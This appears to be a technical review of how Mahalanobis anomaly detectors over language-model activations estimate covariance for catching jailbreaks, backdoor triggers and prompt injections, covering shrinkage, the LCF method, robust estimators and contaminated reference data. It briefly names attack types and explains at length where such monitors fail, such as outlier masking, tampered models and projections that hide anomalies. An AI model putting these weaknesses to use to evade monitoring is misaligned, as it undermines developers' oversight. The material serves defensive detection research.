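# Covariance estimation in Mahalanobis detectors over language-model activations: sample size, shrinkage and contaminated reference data

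## How a Mahalanobis detector over activations works

A Mahalanobis detector is a statistical test for unusual inputs. It uses a distance measure, introduced by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis in 1936, that expresses how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset relative to the data's spread. Developers of language models can use such a detector to look for misuse. They record the model's activations (its internal state) while it handles ordinary requests, summarise them with a mean and a covariance matrix (a table of how the measurements vary, singly and together), and flag any later request whose activations lie far from the mean by this measure. For a modern language model, the covariance matrix has millions of entries. The developer has to estimate all of them from a limited set of examples, some of which may not be ordinary requests.

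### Why model normal activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation. Its length is the dimension, d, which is 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Detectors often keep only one vector per input. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of the prompt, because it reflects everything before it and lets the detector act before the model starts its response.

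Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue that a classifier trained to catch misuse depends on labelled unsafe examples, while new harms and new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) keep appearing outside the labels. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, distinguish such classifiers, which test whether an input is safe, from anomaly detectors, which test whether it resembles earlier data. They trained a safety classifier on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure that the set left out. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations were flagged, the classifier caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis score raised that to 44.8%.

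*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) also tests detectors meant to flag departures from normal behaviour without assuming what triggers them. The detectors did well on some models and tasks but little better than chance on others.

Without labels, a detector catches fewer familiar harms. On the model Ministral 8B, Chen and colleagues' supervised classifier caught 96% of unsafe inputs while flagging 5% of safe ones; their Mahalanobis detector caught 46%. Unusual inputs are also often harmless, but the detector can still flag them. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the monitor with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of them. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to estimate the mean and covariance, it flagged 7.6%. This fix is easy, but it also suggests that a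 few examples can change the estimates substantially.

### The four steps

The method was first applied to deep networks in image recognition. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gave each image class its own mean, used one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the detector flagged 90.9% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where it also beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin.

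A chat model's inputs have no classes, so the simplest detector for such a model uses one mean and one covariance. The defender first collects a reference set, also called calibration data, of n inputs believed to be ordinary. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses 200 examples, while Chen and colleagues pool about 206,000.

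The defender then runs these inputs through the model, takes an activation $x_i$ from each, and computes the mean and the sample covariance:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top$$

Each new input x gets a score, its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\hat\mu)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\hat\mu)}$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference set varies little. Without it, the formula would give ordinary Euclidean distance. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains that if a Gaussian (a bell curve in d dimensions) is fitted to the reference set, ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how unlikely they are under that Gaussian.

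The last step is to set the threshold, the distance above which the detector flags an input. Feng and colleagues set theirs at the distance that 1% of safe test conversations exceed, which makes the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs flagged, 1%. Rules of thumb such as "three standard deviations" don't work here because each direction adds about 1 to the squared distance of a typical benign input. The distance is therefore about the square root of d, or 64 when d is 4,096. Feng and colleagues report typical distances between 50 and 100.

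### Why the smallest eigenvalues weigh most

Every covariance matrix has d principal directions, at right angles to one another, along which the reference set varies without correlation. The variance along direction i is the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. In these terms, which Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use to take the method apart, the squared distance is a plain sum:

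$$D(x)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is how far x lies from the mean along direction i. Dividing by a small eigenvalue gives that direction a large weight.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so benign points form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it. The points A = (2, 2) and B = (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean, and both are an unremarkable two standard deviations from it on each coordinate. A lies along the diagonal, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8/1.9 = 4.2 and its distance is 2.05. B lies across the diagonal, so its squared distance is 8/0.1 = 80 and its distance is 8.9. A detector with a distance threshold of 3 would therefore flag B but not A.

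If a small reference set yields an estimate of 0.02 for the smaller eigenvalue instead of the true 0.1, a harmless point at (0.4, −0.4) gets a distance of 4 instead of 1.8 and is flagged. The same absolute error of 0.08 in the larger eigenvalue, 1.82 instead of 1.9, raises A's distance only from 2.05 to 2.10.

The smallest eigenvalue tends to be too low when estimated from a small sample, which is damaging because the distance formula divides by it. This eigenvalue is the lowest variance that the reference set shows in any direction, and among thousands of directions, some will by chance show less variance than they really have.

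Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment suggests that the low-variance directions provide most of a Mahalanobis detector's performance. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random bad input scores higher than a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their image classifier had 512 directions, of which the top nine held about 70% of the variance. Those nine alone gave an AUROC of 0.881, slightly worse than Euclidean distance at 0.893. The other 503 gave 0.941, as good as the full set at 0.939. The comparison is uneven because the second group has so many more directions. The experiment also used images, but Min and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where the most telling anomalies appear in dimensions that vary little across ordinary inputs.

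### One-class and contrastive scores

The detector described so far is one-class: it knows only benign data. A contrastive detector also fits a mean and covariance to known malicious inputs, and scores a new input by the difference between its two distances:

$$s(x)=D_{\text{benign}}(x)-D_{\text{malicious}}(x)$$

A high score means the input lies far from the benign data and comparatively near the malicious data. Hua and colleagues relate this difference in distances to the log-likelihood ratio, the best possible statistic for telling two known distributions apart. They argue that one-class detectors flag anything unfamiliar as an attack. When they tested JailDAM, a one-class detector of a different design, its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) fell from 0.95 to 0.57 once the test included unfamiliar harmless inputs, such as questions about medical images. Such inputs lie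 far from both the benign and the malicious data, so the two distances partly cancel in a contrastive score.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes a contrastive score for each token as the model writes its reply, using 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions as reference data. The malicious examples make the detector partly dependent on known misuse again, which one-class detection was meant to avoid. Hua and colleagues' detectors missed attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers added five to ten examples of such attacks. Using a second reference set also means estimating a second covariance matrix.

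### Where estimation error enters

Errors get into the score through the mean and the inverse covariance, and into the decision through the threshold.

Error in the estimated mean matters little when the reference set is clean. The squared Mahalanobis distance between the estimated and true means averages d/n. With 4,096 dimensions (d) and 1,000 examples (n), that is about 4, compared with a typical squared score of about 4,096.

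The inverse covariance is a much larger problem, since a matrix of that size has about 8.4 million distinct entries. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained a small language model on five examples per class, kept its 768-dimensional features fixed, and varied only the number of points used to estimate the covariance. The AUROC rose from 0.850 with 60 points to 0.989 with about 30,000, so the features already contained the information needed for the higher score. A covariance estimated from n points has rank at most n − 1, so 60 points leave at least 709 of the 768 directions with an estimated variance of exactly zero. The matrix then has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, ignores those directions.

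These errors carry over to the threshold, which also has an error of its own. Reference examples score too low because they were used in the fit, so a threshold set from their scores flags too many new benign inputs. Min and colleagues try to correct for this by leaving out each of their 200 examples in turn, refitting, and scoring the example they left out. They aimed for a false positive rate of 10%, but in their backdoor tests (on models with a hidden trigger planted in training), the average rates for four models were between 12.5% and 15.7%. They refit only the last stage of their calculation. The means and standard deviations within each layer still come from all 200 examples, which may explain part of the excess.

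### What AUROC leaves out

Most papers in this field report AUROC, which does not reflect this last kind of error because it depends only on the order of the scores. If benign inputs score between 60 and 70 and misuse inputs score between 90 and 100, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even if the threshold is 55 and the detector flags everything.

Small errors in the covariance estimate can greatly raise a detector's false positive rate. If activations were exactly Gaussian with d = 4,096, benign squared distances would average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would be only about 5% above that average. Estimating every eigenvalue 5% too low would raise all squared distances by about 5%, or 216 for a typical input. The same threshold would then flag about half of all benign inputs, while the AUROC would not change. Real activations are less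 regular than this, and a threshold set on fresh benign inputs would absorb the shift.

A detector with a high AUROC can still flag many benign inputs. Hua and colleagues' Mahalanobis version reached an AUROC of 0.986 on one model, but its false positive rate was 15.2% at the threshold they chose. At that rate, a service that receives a million benign messages a day would flag 152,000 of them. They had set the threshold on held-out training data to maximise a weighted combination of balanced accuracy and F1, two measures that trade missed attacks against false alarms. AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order for practical use. On Ministral 8B, Chen and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than a one-class support vector machine (0.892 against 0.829), but at a 5% false positive rate it caught only 46% of unsafe inputs, compared with 69% for the support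 vector machine.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report AUROC in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold. They add that picking one may be difficult when the reference set contains only easy examples but the detector should also treat hard ones as normal.

All of this assumes that the reference set is clean. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) warns that it may not be, and that direct estimates of the mean and covariance can then become unstable. A defender can take one of three views. The first is that a small clean sample is enough with shrinkage, which blends the sample covariance with a simpler matrix so that it inverts stably. The second is that the defender needs an estimator with a high breakdown point, meaning that only a large fraction of bad examples can push the estimate arbitrarily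 far from the truth. The third is that the covariance estimate matters less than which activations the detector reads and how well the reference set matches real traffic. The choice depends on how many examples the estimate needs, how shrinkage and a few wrong examples affect it, and whether an attacker could plant such examples.

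## The case that shrinkage and a small clean sample are enough

A few hundred clean examples are too few to estimate 8.4 million covariance entries accurately, but the case for the common practice is that the detector doesn't need accurate estimates of them all. The defender can reduce the number of dimensions until the sample supports an estimate, apply a standard shrinkage formula to the remaining covariance, and set the threshold on a small set of inputs known to be clean.

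Even crude regularisation can work with a small clean sample. Hua and colleagues fitted a regularised covariance to 414 benign examples, using activations of about 4,096 dimensions from a middle layer of LLaVA, a model that reads images as well as text. The sample had no variance in at least 3,683 directions, so the regularisation had to supply the variance there. The detector still reached an AUROC of 0.994, against 0.955 for the best earlier method. The test was easy, though, since benign and malicious inputs form clearly separate groups in plots of the same data. Hua and colleagues treat the result partly as a warning about the benchmark.

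### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, step by step

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), from Min and colleagues, is a more careful version and probably the best evidence for this view. It is meant for a developer who deploys a third-party model, can read its internal states, and doesn't know whether someone has tampered with it. It needs 200 clean examples and no examples of misuse.

LCF works with the change between adjacent layers instead of the activations themselves. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts each layer's activation $h_\ell$ from the next one:

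$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$$

Min and colleagues expect these changes to be smooth on ordinary inputs and to jump when a hidden trigger or malicious instruction redirects the model. They compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3-8B, and this one separated triggered from clean inputs best.

For each layer, LCF then measures how unusual the change is, with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance:

$$s_\ell=\left\lVert\frac{\delta_\ell-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert_2$$

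Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the per-coordinate mean and standard deviation over the reference set, and the division is coordinate by coordinate. This treats the coordinates as uncorrelated. On Llama-3-8B, it leaves 4,096 variances to estimate per layer instead of 8.4 million covariance entries. With 200 examples, the typical error in each standard deviation is about 5% if the coordinate is roughly Gaussian.

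But the diagonal distance ignores correlation between coordinates. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the full Mahalanobis distance flagged point B but not point A. The diagonal distance is 2.83 for both, so no threshold on it can separate them.

LCF now has one score per layer, which makes 28 scores for Qwen2.5-7B, 32 for Llama-3-8B, 42 for Gemma-2-9B and 48 for Qwen2.5-14B. Since some layers produce larger scores than others, it standardises each layer's score by that score's mean and standard deviation over the reference set. Only at this point does LCF estimate a full covariance matrix, and the matrix is small: 406 distinct entries for 28 layers and 1,176 for 48. Min and colleagues still consider the sample covariance poorly conditioned, meaning that inverting it magnifies small errors. They therefore apply Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which chooses the amount of blending from the data.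 The final score is a Mahalanobis distance over the layers:

$$D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\bar z)}$$

Here z is the vector of standardised layer scores and $\bar z$ is its mean. Modest deviations in many layers can add up to a high score, especially if they break the usual correlations between layers. The calculation finishes before the model generates its first token and changes throughput by less than 0.1%. If D is above the threshold, the system returns a fixed safe message instead of the model's answer.

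### The leave-one-out threshold

Even in 48 dimensions, reference examples score considerably lower than new benign inputs. If the layer scores were Gaussian and LCF used no shrinkage, the squared distance would average about 48 for the 200 reference examples and about 64 for new benign inputs. Shrinkage reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

LCF's leave-one-out scores correct for this. They require 200 refits of a small matrix, which takes little compute. The threshold is the 90th percentile of those scores, with a minimum of 1.0. About 20 of the 200 clean examples lie above it, so the intended false positive rate is 10%.

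Min and colleagues attribute the higher rates in their backdoor tests to random variation in a sample of 200. That would typically move the rate by about two percentage points, up or down. But of their 56 tests, 53 came out above 10%, one at exactly 10%, and two below. The tests are not fully independent, but a result this lopsided looks more like bias than chance.

One likely source of the excess is the stage within each layer, which LCF does not refit. With 200 examples and Gaussian coordinates, the squared distance within a layer averages about 2% more for a new input than for a reference example. If all 4,096 coordinates varied independently, that gap would be nearly one standard deviation of the benign scores in every layer. Real coordinates vary together, which spreads the benign scores more widely and makes the gap matter less. The excess is a weak argument against small samples because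 in either case it is simple to refit every stage for each left-out example or to set the threshold on a separate batch of clean inputs.

Having more data does not remove the need for held-out scores. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) fitted class means and a shared covariance to 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2, a small language model, on 19,138 prompts. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' own distances, which should flag 1% of similar prompts. On 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary-language prompts, the detector had a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 95.5%. That works out to about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary-language prompts. The researchers had also trained the network on the same data, so the covariance may not be the only cause of the extra false alarms.

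### What LCF catches

For the backdoor tests, Min and colleagues combined seven kinds of trigger with two planted behaviours (negative replies and refusals) on four models. Without a defence, the triggers worked almost every time. They then applied LCF to untampered versions of the same models and tried three kinds of jailbreak: "DAN" prompts, which tell the model to act as an unrestricted AI; GCG prompts, which add gibberish found by automated search; and milder role-play.

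| Model | Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | Benign inputs flagged, backdoor tests | DAN caught | GCG caught | Role-play caught | Benign inputs flagged, jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 12.5% | 92% | 65.5% | 62% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 100% | 84.5% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 15.7% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 22.0% |

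The backdoor averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each leave out one tampered model on which about 77% of attacks got through. Including those models raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. CleanGen, a defence that checks the model's output against a trusted second model, let through 1.3% of attacks on Llama-3-8B, 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B. CleanGen needs twice the GPU memory.

If estimating the layer covariance were the main difficulty, models with more layers should have higher false positive rates, since all the models use 200 examples. Qwen2.5-14B does have the most layers and the highest rate in both sets of tests. But Qwen2.5-7B has the fewest layers and still has higher rates than Llama-3-8B. Four models are too few to tell whether covariance estimation is the main difficulty.

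The prompt-injection tests used even less data. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the model has to process, such as an email. Min and colleagues had only 100 clean examples for each of two settings, an email assistant and questions about code. Each fit used 80 examples and left 20 for testing. For Qwen2.5-14B, 80 examples is fewer than two per dimension. LCF still caught every injected text instruction on all four models, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%. On Llama-3-8B, an injected instruction in one email raised the score from 3.52 to 19.02, above the threshold of 5.15.

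Injected code was harder to spot among questions that already contained code. LCF caught 43% of it on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Each model had the same number of examples, so sample size alone cannot explain the misses. Min and colleagues suggest that the injected code isn't distinct enough in the smaller models' activations.

LCF was also weaker on plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. On Llama-3-8B it flagged 27% of them, with an AUROC of 0.647. LLMScan, a supervised detector trained on labelled attacks, reached 0.986, so the model's internal states contained a usable signal that LCF's distance mostly missed. The difference was much smaller on Qwen2.5-14B, where LCF reached 0.937 and LLMScan 0.981.

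### What the layer covariance adds

Min and colleagues also tested a version of LCF that reads only the third layer from the end, with the same diagonal distance but no covariance across layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, 14.2% of backdoor attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 0.9% against full LCF. On the other three models, the attack success rates for the two versions were within 1.5 percentage points of each other. The single-layer version also flagged fewer benign inputs on every model, by up to five percentage points.

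Reading all the layers thus protects a defender who doesn't know which layer will carry the signal. The experiment is weaker evidence about the covariance, because the two versions also differ in the number of layers. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers trained a neural network on Llama-3-8B's standardised layer scores, with labelled examples of triggered inputs, and tested it on kinds of attack it had not seen. The network reduced the share of successful attacks from 9.4% to 5.6%. Labels helped, but the detector with a covariance fitted to 200 clean examples had already caught most of the attacks that the network could catch from those scores.

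### How other detectors make the estimate workable

Other recent detectors reduce the dimension differently, or keep the full dimension and use more data or stronger regularisation. Hua and colleagues' contrastive detector uses a small neural network to compress about 4,096 dimensions to 256. It then fits a separate Gaussian to each source dataset, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage when a dataset has few examples. TrajGuard, by Liu and colleagues, also projects activations to fewer dimensions, and adds a multiple of the identity matrix to each class's covariance.

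A learned projection also has to be estimated. Hua and colleagues trained theirs, which has around a million parameters, on about 2,000 examples. Over 20 training runs on LLaVA's best layer, the standard deviation was only 0.1 percentage points for AUROC but 5.2 points for the false positive rate. They suspect that the projection is too large for its training set and that this makes the results depend on its random starting point. Reducing the dimension made the covariance easier to estimate, but it seems to have moved some of the instability into the projection.

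Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, keep the activations at full dimension. At each layer they compute one mean for safe prompts, one for harmful prompts, and one covariance matrix for both classes. They use a ridge-type estimator, which regularises the matrix so that it has a stable inverse even with few examples. They then learn a weight for each layer.

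| Detector | Dimension of the covariance | Examples | What steadies the estimate | Related tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 28 to 48 layer scores | 200 clean; 80 for prompt injection | Diagonal distances, then Ledoit–Wolf | Single-layer version |
| Hua and colleagues, contrastive | 256, after a learned projection | About 2,000, benign and malicious | Ledoit–Wolf | Type of projection; clustering of the data |
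| Liu and colleagues | Reduced by a projection | 8,000 benign, 10,000 malicious | Multiple of the identity added | None described with the method |
| Yang and colleagues | 768 | 6,905 safe, 12,233 unsafe | One matrix for both classes | Threshold at three percentiles |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Full activation; 4,096 on Llama-3.1-8B | From 100 to the full training set | Ridge-type estimator; one matrix for both classes | Number of examples; Euclidean distance |
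| Chen and colleagues, Mahalanobis baseline | Full activation; about 4,096 on some models | About 206,000 | About 50 examples per dimension | Five random seeds |

None of the tests in the table varies the amount of shrinkage while holding everything else fixed. Developers generally treat the covariance estimator as a standard component and report experiments on the parts they designed themselves. That is reasonable if the estimator makes little difference, but it means these papers offer little direct evidence for that assumption.

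Chrabąszcz and colleagues come closest to a direct test of sample size. They trained their detector on random subsets of the data and measured its average F1 score over eight benchmarks:

| Model | 100 examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 82.7 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.6 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 87.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 86.6 |

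With 1,000 examples, fewer than the number of dimensions in Llama-8B's activations, the detector came within about three points of its final score on every model. In a separate comparison using only the last layer and the full training set, accounting for covariance by replacing Euclidean with Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 score by 6 to 10 points.

This is good evidence for shrinkage in a detector that also has labelled harmful prompts, but weaker evidence for one fitted only to benign data. When two classes share a covariance matrix, the quadratic term $x^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}x$ cancels when the detector compares their squared distances. The resulting score is linear and depends on the inverse covariance only through its product with the difference between the two means. A one-class detector keeps the quadratic term, so covariance errors in every direction affect its score.

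The Mahalanobis baseline of Chen and colleagues is one-class and has by far the largest sample in the comparison. Its AUROC ranged from 0.756 to 0.914 across six models, while a supervised classifier scored at least 0.972 on each. The larger sample evidently did not close that gap. The same researchers offer a theoretical reason why small samples might suffice. Activations may be combinations of a few concepts. For some of their models, about 100 of 16,384 learned features are active on a typical input, and similar inputs mostly share the same ones. They prove that, if activations have this structure, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of features active in a neighbourhood of similar inputs, but only logarithmically with the dimension of the activations. The proof covers a detector designed to use this structure, so a single covariance matrix fitted to all inputs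 may not get the same benefit.

### The assumption about the reference data

All six detectors assume that the reference data are clean, or correctly labelled where there are two classes, and that they resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use. Shrinkage compensates for having too few examples, but it does not correct for violations of either assumption, because the sample covariance gives unsuitable examples the same weight as any others.

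Some developers deliberately match their data to deployment. Yang and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road company, and kept only training prompts shorter than 100 characters because the company's customers typically write short queries. Min and colleagues found that a reference set of general instructions did not transfer to emails or questions about code, so the prompt-injection tests used clean examples from each setting. Two hundred examples may be enough for one narrow use, but a general-purpose assistant would need a reference set that covers many uses.

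Cleanliness is harder to check, and the two tampered models that Min and colleagues left out of their averages suggest what can happen when the reference activations aren't clean. Both models produced backdoor-like outputs even without the trigger. The 200 reference inputs were clean, but the models' activations on them already looked much like those on triggered inputs. The best single layer separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.67, and about 77% of the attacks succeeded.

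## The case for estimators that do not trust the reference data

Robust statistics is the study of estimates from partly wrong data. It deals with cases where most of the reference set is ordinary, a minority isn't, and the defender can't tell which examples are which. On this view, the defender should choose an estimator that a wrong minority can't ruin, rather than assume the set is clean. The two tampered models in Min and colleagues' tests posed a harder problem. The tampering affected the activations for the whole reference set, so a better covariance estimator would not have helped.

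### The breakdown point

*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) defines an estimator's breakdown point as the smallest fraction of examples that must be replaced with arbitrary values to make the estimate useless. A mean is useless once bad examples can move it arbitrarily far. A covariance matrix is useless if its largest eigenvalue grows without limit, because deviations in that direction then add almost nothing to the distance and the detector misses them. It is also useless if its smallest eigenvalue shrinks to zero, because the matrix then has no inverse and the distance is undefined.

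One bad example can ruin the sample mean and the sample covariance. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, give the breakdown point of the sample covariance as 1/(n + 1), or one bad example added to n good ones. If that example lies at distance t from the mean, where t can be arbitrarily large, it moves the mean by t/(n + 1) and adds about t²/n to the variance in its direction.

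Suppose 200 good examples have a variance of 1 in some direction, and the reference set also contains one example 100 standard deviations from their mean. The outlier moves the mean by 0.5 but raises the variance to about 50. A later input that is 10 standard deviations from the mean of the good examples then appears to be only 1.3 away, an effect known as masking. Shrinkage doesn't raise the breakdown point, because the simpler matrix it blends in usually has the average variance in every direction, and the outlier inflates that average too.

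A high breakdown point rules out the worst failure but doesn't guarantee a good detector. Real activations are not arbitrarily large, and an estimate can stay finite while being badly wrong.

### How MCD works

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, is a widely used robust estimator. It estimates the mean and covariance from only the h reference examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it reflects the volume the examples take up. Including a distant bad example would increase that volume, so the selected subset tends to exclude it.

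Checking every subset is impossible. With 200 examples and h = 108, there are more than 10⁵⁸ of them. The FastMCD algorithm, published in 1999, finds an approximate answer:

1. Draw d + 1 examples at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of all n examples from that fit, and keep the h nearest.
3. Fit a new mean and covariance to those h examples, measure all the distances again, and keep the h nearest. Repeat until the subset stops changing.
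4. Do the same from many random starts, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.
5. Multiply the covariance by a constant, because the tightest h examples understate the spread of ordinary data.
6. Reweight: drop only the examples that lie beyond a cutoff that 97.5% of Gaussian data would fall within, and compute the final mean and covariance from all the rest.

Each round of step 3 either lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged, so the search always ends. It can end at a subset that isn't the tightest overall, so the algorithm needs many starts.

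Hubert and colleagues compare ordinary and robust estimates on 59 Italian wines, each with 13 chemical measurements. Distances from the ordinary mean and covariance flagged none of the wines. Distances from the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) fit showed seven clear outliers, which had inflated the ordinary covariance enough to make their own distances look normal.

### Choosing how many examples to keep

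A smaller h tolerates more bad examples but discards more good ones. With h at about half the sample and ten dimensions, the variances from the first five steps are 20.5% as efficient as the ordinary estimates on clean Gaussian data, so they need about five times as many examples for the same precision. Keeping 75% of the examples raises the efficiency to 45.9%. Reweighting raises the half-sample version to 82% without lowering the breakdown point.

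There is also a limit on what any choice of h can achieve. If more than n − h examples are bad, at least one of them has to be in the subset, so a smaller h seems safer. But any d examples lie on a common flat surface, and across that surface they have no variance at all. If h − d bad examples lay on the same surface, the subset would have a determinant of zero and MCD would select it. The number of bad examples needed for breakdown is therefore the smaller of n − h + 1 and h − d. The best compromise is h ≈ (n + d + 1)/2, which gives a breakdown point of about

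$$\frac{n-d+1}{2n}$$

No other affine-equivariant covariance estimator can do better. Affine equivariance means that rotating, stretching or shifting the data changes the estimate to match, so the distances don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five examples per dimension to avoid excessive noise, and at least two for MCD to be usable across the full range of h. The table applies the formula and this advice to two illustrative cases and several of the reference sets described earlier.

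| Reference set | d | n | Highest breakdown point | Examples per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small illustrative case | 15 | 200 | 46.5% | 13.3 |
| Min and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B layer scores | 28 | 200 | 43% | 7.1 |
| Min and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B layer scores | 48 | 200 | 38% | 4.2 |
| The same model, prompt-injection tests | 48 | 80 | 20% | 1.7 |
| Large illustrative case | 4,096 | 5,000 | 9% | 1.2 |
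| Chen, Kur and colleagues' pooled data | about 4,096 | about 206,000 | 49% | about 50 |
| Hua and colleagues, LLaVA | about 4,096 | 414 | MCD undefined | 0.1 |

The 9% in the large illustrative case is mostly theoretical. To reach it, MCD has to estimate a 4,096-dimensional covariance matrix from 4,548 examples, and the estimate would be far too noisy to invert safely. With fewer examples than dimensions, every subset's covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, so MCD cannot use the determinant to choose between subsets.

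Even with 206,000 examples, computation is a problem. FastMCD relies on at least one random start containing no bad examples. In the 15-dimensional case with 20 bad examples out of 200, about 17% of starts are clean, so a few dozen starts are plenty. In 4,096 dimensions, a start needs 4,097 examples. If 1% of a very large reference set is bad, the chance that all 4,097 are good is about one in 10¹⁸. A later version, DetMCD, avoids random starts by computing six rough robust estimates and improving each one. But Hubert and colleagues describe the existing MCD algorithms, even so, as slow and less robust in high dimensions.

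MCD is a much better fit for the layer scores in Min and colleagues' detector. For the models with 28 and 32 layers, 200 examples are enough to meet the advice of five per dimension. The detector's earlier stage needs only a mean and standard deviation for each coordinate, and robust one-dimensional estimates can tolerate nearly 50% contamination regardless of the number of coordinates. A developer could therefore make both stages robust without collecting more data.

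### Ways round the dimension limit

For full activations, the defender has to give something up. The minimum regularised covariance determinant (MRCD) gives up affine equivariance. It chooses the subset H that minimises

$$\det\{\rho T+(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_H)\}$$

where T is a fixed target, such as the identity matrix, and ρ sets how much of it to blend in. This is shrinkage inside the search for the tightest subset. The blended matrix always has an inverse, even with fewer examples than dimensions, and the repeated refitting still works. Hubert and colleagues report good results in simulations with 1,000 dimensions, about a quarter of the dimension of Llama-3-8B's activations.

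Regularisation also removes the dimension from the breakdown formula. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* proves this for a related version of MCD that sets a minimum for every eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue then can't reach zero, and the largest stays bounded as long as at most n − h examples are bad. With 5,000 examples and h = 2,501, the breakdown point is 50% instead of 9%. But a higher breakdown point doesn't make the estimate more accurate. In directions where the subset has little or no variance, the estimate comes from the minimum or the target, and a Mahalanobis distance gives these directions the most weight.

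Random projection instead multiplies each activation by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers to produce a much shorter vector, and the defender runs MCD on the short vectors. The projection requires no training and, with high probability, roughly preserves the Euclidean distances between examples, but a Mahalanobis detector depends on more than those distances.

Suppose half of 4,096 directions have a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 0.01. An anomaly shifts an input by 10 units, or 100 standard deviations, along one of the low-variance directions. In the full space, this adds 10,000 to a squared distance that is normally about 4,096, give or take 90. A random projection to 50 dimensions preserves the shift of 10 units but mixes noise from all the directions into every new coordinate, giving each a variance of about 41. The anomaly now adds about 2.4 to a squared distance that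 is normally 50, give or take 10, so the detector would almost certainly miss it. The loss would be smaller if the anomaly were in a high-variance direction, or if a few directions held nearly all the variance.

### What the theory promises

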